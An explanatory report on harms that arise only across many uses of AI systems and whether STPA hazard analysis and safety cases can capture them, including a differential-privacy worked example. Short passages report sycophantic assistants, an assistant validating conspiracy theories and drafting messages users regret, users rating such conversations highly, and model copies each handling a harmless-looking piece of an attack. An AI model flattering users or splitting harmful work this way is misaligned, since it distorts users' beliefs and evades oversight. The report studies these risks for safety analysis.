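# Harms that arise only across many uses of an AI system, and whether hazard analysis can represent them

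## What a hazard is and how harm can arise only in aggregate

Aggregate harm is harm that becomes significant, or exists at all, only across many interactions with a system. For example, exhaust from a million cars in one city makes people ill, though no single car's exhaust has a measurable effect on anyone's health. AI systems that a large part of a population uses every day could do harm in the same way.

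Skill loss is one example. Physicians who use software to find lesions on scans may get worse at finding them unaided. If this happens to most of a profession, too few people may remain who can do the work when the software fails.

People's writing and beliefs may also become more alike when millions of them use the same few models to draft essays and test opinions. Researchers call this homogenization, a fall in the variety of outputs, writing, decisions or beliefs across a population.

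Uplift is how much AI help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. An uplift too slight to matter in one conversation may produce many extra frauds or attacks over millions of queries.

People who classify AI incidents already separate out harms that arise only in aggregate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes each harm by where it first arose: in the system's own outputs, in people's use of the system, or in the wider systems around it, such as labour markets and institutions. Its coding rule always puts aggregate-only harms in the last group, labelled "systemic". That label places the harm outside the product but doesn't show who could have prevented it. Safety engineering, the discipline used to make aircraft and reactors safe, is largely a set of methods for working out who could have prevented a harm, and it starts from hazards.

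### Losses, hazards and the line around the system

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In the early 2000s she proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model in which losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not any part breaks. She and John Thomas developed a hazard analysis method from it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Their *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps. The analyst first names the losses and hazards and sets the system's boundary, then maps who controls what inside it, then lists the control actions that could lead to a hazard, and finally looks for reasons why someone or something might take those actions.

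In the Handbook, a loss involves something of value to stakeholders. Losses usually include death, injury and property damage, but they can also include a failed mission, a leaked secret, a ruined reputation or anything else the stakeholders find unacceptable. This covers all three cases above. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI and tried it on three systems, including a text-to-image generator that artists use for storyboards. Their six losses for the generator include "loss of creativity" and "loss of diversity". An analyst can therefore list the loss of a professional skill, or of a diversity of views, without changing the method.

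Hazards are harder to identify than losses. For the use of the generator, Rismani and colleagues give the example of disseminating false or harmful content, which they link to losses of quality and reputation, not to the loss of diversity.

The Handbook defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that, in a worst-case environment, will lead to a loss. What counts as a hazard therefore depends on the system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. The Handbook treats this boundary as an abstraction that the analyst chooses. For engineering purposes, the most useful boundary encloses the parts over which the system's designers have some control.

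For example, three things may contribute to deaths after an accident at a nuclear power plant: a release of radioactive material, a nearby city, and a wind blowing from the plant towards the city. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, and they may have had no say in where the city stands. The release is therefore the hazard. The wind and the city are part of the environment, and the analyst assumes the worst about them.

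Which hazards an analyst identifies depends on where they draw the system's boundary. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a chemical plant. The plant may start out far from any town, but over the years people move closer, because they want to live near their jobs or because land beside a smelly plant is cheap. The plant's designers can do nothing about this, so for them the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals, and the houses are part of the environment. A local government can act through zoning laws and evacuation plans. If the analyst includes the local government in the system, houses near the plant become a condition that someone in the system could have prevented.

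Leveson would hold designers responsible only for the factors they can control. She also thinks someone should analyse the larger sociotechnical system (the technology together with the people and institutions around it), because a hazard that is expensive to control in one component may be cheap to control elsewhere. These two commitments fit together for a chemical plant, because a town council can use its zoning powers to control factors that the plant's designers can't. They are harder to reconcile for AI, because it is much less obvious who has comparable powers over what a few hundred million people come to believe.

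### Who counts as a controller

In STPA, a controller is a person, organization or program that can act to keep a process within limits. It sends control actions to the process, gets feedback, and relies on a model of the process's state. The Handbook uses "control" broadly to include government regulation, insurance, the courts, workplace culture and self-interest, since all of these can constrain behaviour. A control diagram can therefore include a medical licensing board as well as a software filter.

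The Handbook's own example, air traffic control, happens to involve aggregate harm. If every airline picked its schedule freely and they all tried to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, each schedule would make sense for the airline that chose it, but together the schedules would produce chaos. The remedy was to add a controller above all the airlines, with authority over how many aircraft land and how far apart they stay, and this didn't require finding a fault in any single flight plan.

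A comparable controller of AI use would have to meet four conditions, which Thomas (2024) lists in *STPA Introduction* and takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. It must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, be able to find out what that state is, and have a model of the system. An AI provider plainly meets the second condition, at least for its own product, because it can refuse requests, retrain the model or close accounts. Finding out the state is harder. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, points out that a user may act on the assistant's guidance, come to regret it, and never return to the conversation to say so. In that case the provider misses the harm even though it has the transcript.

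### The safety case

Engineers who have done a hazard analysis often have to convince someone else of the result, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a compelling case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Two papers that applied the idea to frontier AI keep this restriction in looser words. Clymer and colleagues refer to deployment to a particular setting, and Buhl and colleagues to deployment in a given way.

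That restriction is easy to satisfy for a reactor on a known site, but the "given operating environment" of a general-purpose assistant is something like everyday life, which changes as people adapt to the assistant.

Feakins and colleagues also object that much of the AI literature uses a safety case only to justify the decision to deploy, whereas assurance engineers maintain one from the first design decisions until decommissioning. This makes a large difference for aggregate harm. On the day of release there have been no interactions, so a safety case completed that day can contain at most a forecast of the total harm from many small harms. Engineers who keep updating the safety case could at least compare that forecast with what happened.

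### Three criteria, and the trouble with the third

The Handbook gives three tests for a well-formed hazard:

- It is a state or condition of the system. It is neither a fact about the environment nor a fault in one component.
- It leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. It need not do so every time, since a toxic cloud may drift out to sea.
- It is a state that the designers want to prevent, as opposed to one that the system must normally be in to do its job.

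The Handbook illustrates the third test with the phrase "aircraft in flight". An aircraft in flight could crash, and in a bad enough environment it will, but nobody can prevent this state and still use the aircraft to fly. The proper hazard is that two aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation. Leveson argues on the same ground against defining a hazard as anything with "the potential to do harm". Almost every state of every system has that potential, so a list of such hazards would not help a designer. Rismani and colleagues use a similarly loose definition, in which a hazard "could be a potential source of harm". Under it, the mere fact that most of a profession uses an AI tool would count as a hazard, and the only way to remove it would be to withdraw the tool.

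STPA copes well with accidents in which no single interaction goes wrong, so this is not what makes aggregate harms difficult. Thomas's favourite example is the Mars Polar Lander, which deployed its legs as planned while descending. The footpad sensors registered the vibration, within their specification. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as its specification required. The spacecraft fell the remaining distance, about 40 metres according to the Handbook, and was destroyed. Every component worked as designed, but "engines off while the lander is still above the ground" is a good hazard because no part of the mission called for that state.

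With skill loss, the same events make up both the wanted state and the harmful one. A physician consults the tool, the tool is right, and the patient gets the correct treatment, as intended. When ten thousand physicians do this every day, more patients get the correct treatment, but this may also be how the physicians lose their skill. Listing "physicians rely on the tool" as a hazard is therefore like listing "aircraft in flight", because both describe the system operating as intended.

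If there is a way out, it is to look for a narrower state, as aviation did. Minimum separation is a relation between two aircraft, and both may be following their routes correctly when they lose it, so a hazard does not have to belong to any single component. By analogy, "fewer physicians can work unaided than the hospitals need during an outage" looks like a legitimate hazard. It is a state, it leads to deaths in a worst-case environment (a long outage), and hospitals can benefit from the tool without being in it.

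But aviation has an agreed numerical separation standard and a controller who can see both aircraft, and the analogy takes both for granted. The Handbook warns against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it doesn't specify what counts as unsafe. "An unsafe degree of similarity in people's opinions" has this problem, since it doesn't specify how similar is too similar. In Leveson's account, there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid, so a threshold may be legitimate because people agreed on it rather than discovered it. The stakeholders still have to agree on one, and somebody has to be able to measure the similarity.

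General-purpose systems make the boundary of an analysis harder to draw. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" of their image generator was too vague to determine whether anyone could control a given hazard within it, because people might use the demo for anything. They therefore drew the boundary tightly around making and publishing one particular output, where someone can exert control through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. This is sensible for false or harmful images, but it seems like the wrong direction for loss of diversity, since a boundary around one storyboard leaves out all the others it might resemble. They do connect the separate boundaries through shared control actions and feedback, so that interactions across them stay visible. However, their three case studies do not test whether such links can represent a property that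 exists only across a million storyboards.

### Four forms of aggregate harm

Aggregate harms differ in how the total harm depends on the individual uses, and this relationship determines what a controller would have to know. Four forms account for most aggregate harms, and a real case often combines several. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the mechanisms.

**Additive harm** equals the sum of small expected harms from single interactions. Let an assistant handle 100 million interactions a day, each with a one in ten million chance of causing a serious harm. The expected number of harms is

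100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10 per day.

If the interactions are independent, a day without any harm has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰ and would occur roughly once in sixty years. But a test team that ran a million conversations before release would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm. *Who's in Charge?* measured how often real conversations had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and stresses that even rates that look low matter for assistants used at large scale. It also shows why one average rate can mislead. Software development made up about 40% of interactions and carried minimal risk, while conversations about relationships and lifestyle, a smaller share of the traffic, had a rate of around 8%. If a provider's users shifted from coding towards personal advice, the number of conversations with this potential would rise even though the model had not changed.

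This is the easiest of the four forms for an engineer to handle. The total harm is the number of interactions times the rate of harm per interaction, so at a given volume, a limit on the total converts directly into a limit on the rate. To get from ten harms a day to one, the provider has to cut the rate to a tenth or serve a tenth as many interactions.

**Threshold harm** begins once a running total or a population share passes a limit. Suppose that a region has 100 radiologists and needs 20 who can read scans unaided to get through a software outage. The first 80 to lose the skill cause no loss of cover, but the 81st does. An evaluator who measured the harm per interaction before that point would correctly report zero. It also makes little sense to blame the 81st radiologist, or the software that radiologist used, because the order in which people lost the skill is an accident. If two companies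 supply the software and 45 radiologists lose the skill through each company's product, the total of 90 exceeds the limit of 80, although neither company's share does.

**Distributional harm** lies in how outcomes are spread or correlated across people. Suppose 100 people each ask for advice on the same decision, and the advice is wrong 10% of the time. They could each ask a different adviser, with the advisers erring independently. Or they could all ask the same model, which gives everyone the same answer, so the advice is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them.

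| | 100 independent advisers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person gets wrong advice | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of people with wrong advice | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that at least one person gets wrong advice | 99.997% | 10% |
| Chance that a majority gets wrong advice | about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10% |

The first two rows are identical in both worlds, and they are the only rows that an accuracy test of single answers can measure. The last row differs by a factor of more than 10²³. If the 100 people are voters, committee members, or banks deciding whether to sell, the group as a whole practically never goes wrong in the independent world but goes wrong one time in ten in the shared world.

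The row above it shows the opposite result. If the loss is that at least one person gets bad advice, the shared model is safer. Whether correlation is good or bad therefore depends on the loss, so the analyst has to specify the loss before using the calculation to assess safety.

The risk also doesn't require everyone to use the model. If 51 of the 100 people use it and the rest ask independent advisers, a wrong answer from the model is still enough to make the majority wrong, and the chance of that stays at 10%. If only 40 use it, at least 11 of the other 60 must also err, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. So the risk depends heavily on market share, which testing the model's answers can't reveal. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the same structure, which it calls monoculture, where hundreds of applications rely on one model and a single failure becomes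 widespread and synchronized. The paper gathers definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and concludes that the collective harm sometimes exceeds the sum of the individual harms.

**Feedback harm** grows because earlier interactions change later ones. If each use makes harm in the next use 1% more likely, the risk at the hundredth use is about 2.7 times the starting risk. An evaluator who tests only fresh conversations will measure the starting risk. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges distress, offers a plausible explanation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions the assistant adapts to the explanations that the user accepts, the user returns for more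 of them, and other explanations of the disagreement become harder to consider. Li and colleagues argue that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. The same replies in another order could have a different effect, and a later reply can undo an earlier mistake.

The aggregate in this example is one person's history, and the provider could in principle see all of it. Feedback can also run through institutions, for example when an office repeatedly relies on similar AI recommendations and a bias in its decisions becomes entrenched. That history is spread across many users and perhaps several providers.

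How much feedback harm occurs is uncertain. Li and colleagues offer their user only as an illustration, and the experiments they cite have mixed results. In one, three weeks with a sycophantic assistant (one that agrees too readily) changed where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. In a second experiment, lasting four weeks, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so unhappiness may have led people to use it more rather than the reverse. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for their users' well-being, draws on accounts from the families of people who came to harm. The families describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and rarely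 a single catastrophic reply. Their accounts cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they support the paper's narrower claim that evaluations of single sessions will tend to miss it.

### What a rate per interaction leaves out

The rate of harm per interaction does not determine the aggregate outcome on its own in any of the four forms. An evaluator must also know the volume for additive harm, the running total and the limit for threshold harm, the correlation and the market shares for distributional harm, and the history for feedback harm. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained no unacceptable response, an inference that ignores these other quantities. The table of advisers is an extreme case that supports their warning, since the evaluator can know the error rate exactly and still not know whether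 a wrong majority is a one in ten event or practically impossible.

A provider can observe only some of these missing quantities. It knows exactly how many queries it handles, may know the history of each account, and can estimate its market share. It cannot see how many radiologists in a region still read scans unaided, or what a user it refused went on to ask a competitor. It can also change only some of what it sees. Since the useful boundary encloses what somebody can control, choosing the boundary for aggregate harms means choosing whom to treat as the controller.

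There are two main candidates for the boundary. A provider boundary encloses everything that one AI provider runs and can change, across all its uses. A population boundary also encloses the users, institutions, other providers and regulators. Can an analyst write harms like skill loss, homogenization and cumulative uplift as hazards at all, and if so, within which boundary? Few authors have addressed this question in these terms, so this report partly reconstructs the positions on it from methods devised for other purposes.

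One view is that it is enough to draw the system boundary around the provider. A provider can count, monitor and alter its whole deployment, so engineers can state hazards for that deployment much as they would for a fleet of aircraft. A second view is that the analysis must cover the whole population, because the decisive states, such as the share of a profession that has kept a skill, exist only at that level. Leveson's analysis of the painkiller Vioxx extended that far, examining the system of drug regulation that let it onto the market. The third view is that a safety case should cover only one system in one stated use, and that aggregate harms, however serious, are a matter for public policy and for long-term monitoring by others.

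## The view that hazards can be stated over everything one provider deploys

An analyst who draws the boundary around one provider can treat its whole deployment as a system instead of examining each interaction separately. At any moment, the deployment has a running total of what it has done and a rate at which it is doing it. The provider can measure both numbers and act if either is too high. "The total is over the limit" could therefore be a hazard, even if nobody can find fault with any single interaction.

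Engineers already work with limits that apply across many uses of a system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites an aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight hour. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, this means fewer than one such failure per century on average, so nobody could check the requirement by watching one flight.

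### A worked example: the privacy budget

Privacy research offers the clearest example of an aggregate harm that a single organization can add up and limit. Suppose a hospital lets outside researchers ask how many of its patients have a certain disease. An exact answer can expose a patient, because anyone who knows every other patient's diagnosis can work out the remaining one by subtraction. The hospital's software therefore adds random noise to each count. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how much protection the noise gives.

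The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. Let M be the program that produces the noisy answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much an answer can reveal about one person. At ε = 0.01, e^ε is about 1.01, so one patient's record can change the probability of any answer by only about 1%. For a count, the software can achieve this by adding noise that puts the answer off by 100 patients on average. This error obscures any one patient's contribution to the count but matters little in a study of a million patients.

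A single answer is therefore nearly harmless, but 10,000 answers may not be. If the software draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can ask the same question 10,000 times and average the answers to cancel most of the noise. The standard deviation of the noise falls from about 141 patients to 1.4, while the targeted patient changes the count by 1. Suppose the attacker knows all the other records and thinks there is a 50% chance that this patient has the disease. The attacker would then guess correctly about 50.2% of the time with one answer, about 64% with the average of 10,000, and over 99.9% with the average of a million.

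Mathematicians have proved theorems about how these small leaks combine. According to basic composition, the costs simply add up: if a program answers k queries with costs ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ, all the answers together are (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ)-differentially private. For 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01, the total is

10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

A guarantee with ε = 100 is worthless because it allows one record to make an answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a number with 44 digits.

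Basic composition is pessimistic, since it assumes that every answer leaks as much as it can in the same direction. In reality the noise makes some answers point towards the truth and others away from it. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a result known as advanced composition. It gives a much smaller total for large numbers of queries, in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small probability δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the definition. For k queries that each cost ε,

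ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1).

With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives

ε_total = 0.01 × √(20,000 × 11.513) + 100 × 0.01005 ≈ 4.799 + 1.005 ≈ 5.8.

A total of 5.8 is still weak protection because, leaving δ aside, one record can make a set of answers about 330 times as likely. A hospital might prefer a budget of 1. At ε = 0.01 per query, it could then answer 100 queries with basic composition, or 400 with advanced composition and the same δ.

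We can now state the hazard as "the cumulative privacy loss exceeds the budget", which passes all three of the Handbook's tests. It is a state of the hospital's system that depends on the answers the software has given. The system can enter this state without any component failing. It leads to a loss in a worst-case environment, where an attacker knows everyone else's diagnosis and collects every answer. The designers can also prevent it while the system does its job.

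The third test caused trouble for skill loss, but here the harmful state is distinct from the wanted one. The hospital wants to answer queries, so "the software answers queries about patients" would be as useless a hazard as "aircraft in flight". The hospital has to prevent the software from going over the limit of 1. It can stop after 400 queries, or it can answer all 10,000 by reducing the ε of each to 0.002, which requires five times as much noise.

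The remaining steps of STPA are straightforward. The controller is a program that records how much of the budget has been used and checks this ledger before each answer. An unsafe control action would be to answer a query that exceeds the remaining budget. This might happen because two departments keep separate ledgers for the same patients, or because an administrator resets the ledger every January although attackers still have last year's answers. In both cases the controller's process model is wrong because the ledger understates how much the answers have revealed.

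This example is unusually tidy for two reasons. Before answering a query, the program can calculate the maximum privacy loss the answer could cause. The theorems also hold for any sequence of queries, including ones that an attacker chooses after seeing earlier answers, regardless of what else the attacker knows. An AI provider has neither advantage for most of the harms in question. Nobody can calculate in advance how much one reply will add to a stranger's chance of committing fraud, or how much practice a physician will lose because of it, and no theorem covers how such amounts combine. The privacy budget shows that an analyst can write an aggregate harm as a hazard within one organization's boundary. To do the same for AI, a provider would usually have to estimate the total harm from samples of past use.

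### What PHASE counts as accumulation

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to AI in a method called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They claim that it can detect hazards at the level of the whole system, including those "from accumulation of disparate issues". If this covered accumulation over millions of uses, providers would already have a method for finding such hazards.

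The three case studies illustrate what the claim covers. The first is a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts late-onset sepsis (a dangerous infection) in premature infants before doctors suspect it. The second is a reinforcement learning program, under development in Canada, that would set insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each dose. The third is the image generator for storyboards.

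In most of their examples, different problems accumulate within one process. A gap in the training data and a clinician's misunderstanding of an alert may together lead to a misdiagnosis that neither would have caused alone. Such cases are a good reason to analyse the whole system, but they differ from aggregate harm, in which the same ordinary event happens many times.

The sepsis study does include one case of repetition. Rismani and colleagues list the early warning system issuing too many alerts as an unsafe control action. One false alarm is a minor problem for a physician, but frequent false alarms lead physicians to ignore the alerts or switch them off, and then they may miss a real infection. This is a feedback harm, since earlier alarms change how physicians respond to later ones. It fits one of the study's hazards, that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late. An analysis limited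 to the clinical use of one system can represent this harm because the same system issues all the alarms.

The image generator is a harder test, because its losses include creativity and diversity. In their supplement, Rismani and colleagues draw three boundaries for this case, list three hazards within each, and mark which losses each hazard can lead to. All nine hazards trace to loss of creativity, loss of diversity or both:

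| Boundary | Hazard | Loss of creativity | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | The dataset lacks good pairs of text and image | Yes | |
| Preparing the training data | The dataset contains harmful content | | Yes |
| Preparing the training data | The dataset lacks diverse representation | Yes | Yes |
| Building the model into a product | The image does not match the prompt | Yes | |
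| Building the model into a product | The system cannot generate an image | Yes | Yes |
| Building the model into a product | The system generates an unsafe image | | Yes |
| An artist's use of the product | The artist cannot create a video | Yes | |
| An artist's use of the product | The video does not meet the client's requirements | Yes | |
| An artist's use of the product | The video spreads false and harmful information | | Yes |

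The last row goes further than the paper's main text, which links false or harmful content only to losses of quality and reputation.

Although the losses sound like losses to a whole culture, each hazard concerns one training dataset, one image or one video. If a million artists each received a good image that matched their prompt, and all the images were in the same style, all nine hazards could be absent. This follows from the choice to draw the last boundary around a single output. The intended loss may also be different. The supplement describes it as a loss of diversity "in generated image", and the developers interviewed for the paper associated diversity with serving a diverse audience.

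The supplement also mentions one effect on a whole population, the impact of English-word filters on "lexical change" (change in a language's vocabulary). The authors believe nobody had recognized this risk before, but no hazard in the tables describes that change.

Someone defending the provider boundary could still build on this analysis. "The dataset lacks diverse representation" describes a collection, since a single picture can't be diverse. A provider could describe its output in the same way, for example "the images generated this month are less varied than the agreed minimum". It has access to the images, could calculate their average similarity, and could retrain the model if they became too similar. The method allows such a hazard, although the case study doesn't contain one.

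A hazard stated over everything one provider deploys would cover only part of how images become alike. If artists copy a style from one another, the provider's output is only one cause of the similarity. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that social influence is hard to capture in STPA because it describes relationships as control and feedback.

### Drawing the line around the whole deployment

An earlier proposal, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), treats everything a developer deploys as one system, the "AI macrosystem", which consists of advanced AI models, other software and humans. Its example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the protocols for changing the scope of the deployment. Users, online services and physical infrastructure belong to the "deployment setting", the environment that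 the macrosystem interacts with. The division between macrosystem and deployment setting is nearly the same as the provider boundary.

Clymer and colleagues also set a period of time, the "deployment window". The developer has to argue that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during that window is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. This is a limit on a total. If the macrosystem handles 100 million interactions a day for 100 days, there are 10 billion interactions in the window. Should each carry the same small, independent risk, that risk can be at most about

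0.001 / 10,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹³.

No developer could establish such a low number by sampling conversations. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons evaluations may miss the danger. Some inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in deployment. Users may also collectively put more effort into bypassing the safeguards than the evaluators did. So the developer needs an argument that covers many interactions at once, for example that the AI systems couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

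The analysis has six steps. The developer defines the macrosystem and where it will operate, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as an AI agent and the classifier that monitors it. The last two steps are to check whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then whether several could do so by interacting. An analyst could use the final step to look for aggregate harms, such as an attack in which separate copies of a model each help with a harmless-looking part.

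However, the framework covers only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The AI systems count as causing a catastrophe only if it would have been unlikely without their direct involvement. The analysis would include a gradual loss of skill only if it helped cause a catastrophe. To use the macrosystem for other aggregate harms, a developer would have to keep its boundary but change the list of unacceptable outcomes.

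### Following the harm into society

A limit on a provider's total is hard to justify unless someone knows how the total affects people outside the boundary. Probabilistic risk assessment is one way to estimate this. Engineers at nuclear power plants use it to identify sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and to estimate how probable each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to AI. They start with a property of one AI system, such as a capability or internet access, and trace the steps by which it could harm individuals, society or the environment. They also work backwards from possible harms to the properties that make them possible.

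Their "propagation operators" describe how a risk grows or changes between these steps. One of them, "accrual", is what this report calls additive harm, in which small harms add up to a large one. Mass use makes this more likely. Their example is an AI system whose diagnoses are systematically biased. The small harms accrue as more patients receive a diagnosis. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same group of patients is at a disadvantage wherever they go. Medical practice then adapts to the systems and comes to rely on them, and the result is a public health problem. The example therefore combines additive, distributional and feedback harm.

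An analyst using STPA assumes the worst about the environment, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues estimate how likely each step is. In principle, their method would let a provider calculate an acceptable rate of biased diagnoses from the amount of public harm that people are willing to accept. Without that calculation, any limit on the rate is partly guesswork.

The calculation would be rough in practice. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands for likelihood and severity because they think exact probabilities would be falsely precise for unprecedented events. They expect assessors to rely on structured expert judgement for most steps that take place in society. Their spreadsheet for applying the method was an early version that its first users were still testing.

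Predicting a step is also different from controlling it. In the example of biased diagnoses, the provider could retrain its own model, but it couldn't stop other companies from selling similar ones. A provider can use risk assessment to learn more about what happens outside its boundary, but this doesn't extend what it controls.

### What a provider can measure

The hospital's ledger is exact, but an AI provider has to sample its conversations to learn what happens in them. In *Who's in Charge?*, for example, researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used Clio, a tool for studying large numbers of conversations while protecting users' privacy.

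The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They rated conversations for the *potential* to cause this. For instance, some users spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking Claude what to write to a romantic partner, and appeared to send its messages word for word. The researchers treat this as a potential distortion of the users' actions.

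Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 interactions showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers regard as making disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself.

*Who's in Charge?* also looked for a trend in conversations for which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers don't know what caused the rise. Different people may have started to submit feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. This uncertainty makes the rate hard to use for control, because retraining the model might not help if the users had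 changed.

A provider also can't assume its users will alert it to the problem. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. A provider that measured success by approval could train the assistant to do more of what it should be limiting. It needs a separate measurement, such as the one in this study.

There are several reasons why a rate of worrying conversations is not yet a loss:

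- **The researchers seldom saw what happened next.** They did find users who took real-world actions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and others who regretted sending messages it had drafted. These cases establish that the harm sometimes occurs, but they don't reveal what fraction of the flagged conversations lead to it.
- **The rate counts conversations and not people.** A thousand flagged conversations could involve a thousand people once each, or ten people a hundred times each. For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each transcript separately. They argue that repeated instances compound, but their data can't show by how much.
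- **The rate doesn't reveal what would have happened otherwise.** Someone who got bad advice from Claude might have got worse advice from a friend, or might have made a better decision alone.

The measure also leaves out some harms that a provider might want to limit. Under this framework, people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill but are not disempowered. Skill loss counts as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. A hospital worried about software outages would need a different measure.

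The provider can still use the rate to write a hazard, because a hazard doesn't have to be a loss. For example, "more than one in 2,000 conversations have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs" describes a state of the deployment. This state leads to a loss if enough users believe what they read and act on it, and the assistant can do its job without the deployment entering it.

The figure of one in 2,000 is arbitrary, though, and the study gives no basis for setting it. To choose a better one, stakeholders would need at least a rough idea of how often such conversations end in something the user regrets. The provider would also need a very accurate way to detect such conversations. Suppose the true rate is one in 2,000, and the detector finds every such conversation but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Two thirds of the flags would then be false, and the measured rate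 would be three times the true one.

### Two providers, each within its limit

Suppose two hospitals hold records on the same patient, and each keeps to a privacy budget of 1. Under basic composition, someone who queries both can reach a total privacy loss of 2. If the patient wanted a limit of 1.5, the total could exceed it even though each hospital kept to its budget. However small each hospital's budget is, enough hospitals can together exceed any limit. Similarly, AI providers can each stay within their own limits but together exceed a limit on the total.

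If each hospital assumed the worst about its environment, as STPA recommends, it would have to assume that the others had already used the patient's whole limit. Its own budget would be zero, so answering any query would put it in the hazardous state. The hazard would fail the third test after all, because the only way to prevent it would be to shut down the service.

A more practical answer is to divide the limit. If each of the two hospitals is allotted 0.75, each can write its own hazard and keep its own ledger without knowing what the other is doing. The patient's total stays within 1.5 if neither hospital exceeds its share. The provider boundary is then wide enough for daily control, but somebody still has to set the shares, check that both hospitals keep to them, and decide what happens when a third hospital opens. Like the controller who allocates landings at Heathrow, this person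 or organization would have authority over all the operators and be outside the boundary of each.

How much a provider can achieve without such an allocation depends on the form of the harm. Suppose two AI providers each contribute to ten frauds a day. If the first reduces its number to one, the total falls from 20 to 11 even if the second changes nothing, as long as the people the first refuses don't switch to the second. A provider's limit on its own total is therefore useful for additive harm, even if nobody coordinates the industry.

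This is less true of threshold harm. In the radiology example, the region could cope with at most 80 radiologists losing the skill, and each company's software accounted for 45. If only one company had kept its number down to 40, the total would have been 85, and the region would still have been short of radiologists in an outage. If both had, the total would have been 80, and the region would have had just enough. Neither company can tell from its own figures whether 40 is safe.

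## The view that the boundary must enclose the whole population

Neither software company in that example determines the limit of 80 radiologists. The limit depends on how many scans arrive during an outage, how many of them one person can read in a day, and how many radiologists the region employs. The number who can still read scans unaided also changes for reasons the companies don't control, such as older radiologists retiring or a medical school changing its training. An analyst who wants to describe this state therefore has to include the hospitals, the medical schools and both companies.

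The companies couldn't work out from their own records how many radiologists can still work unaided. Suppose radiologists in two regions use the same software on the same number of scans and accept its findings equally often, but only hospitals in the first region also have every radiologist read some scans with the software switched off. After ten years, 60 radiologists in the first region might still be able to work unaided, but only 15 in the second, too few to cover an outage. The logs from the two regions would look the same because they wouldn't record the practice done without the software. Somebody would have to test the radiologists to tell the regions apart.

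The range of views among the public is just as hard for one company to see. A provider may know that a million people asked its assistant about an election and got similar answers, but not whether they then read different newspapers, argued with their neighbours or asked another company's assistant.

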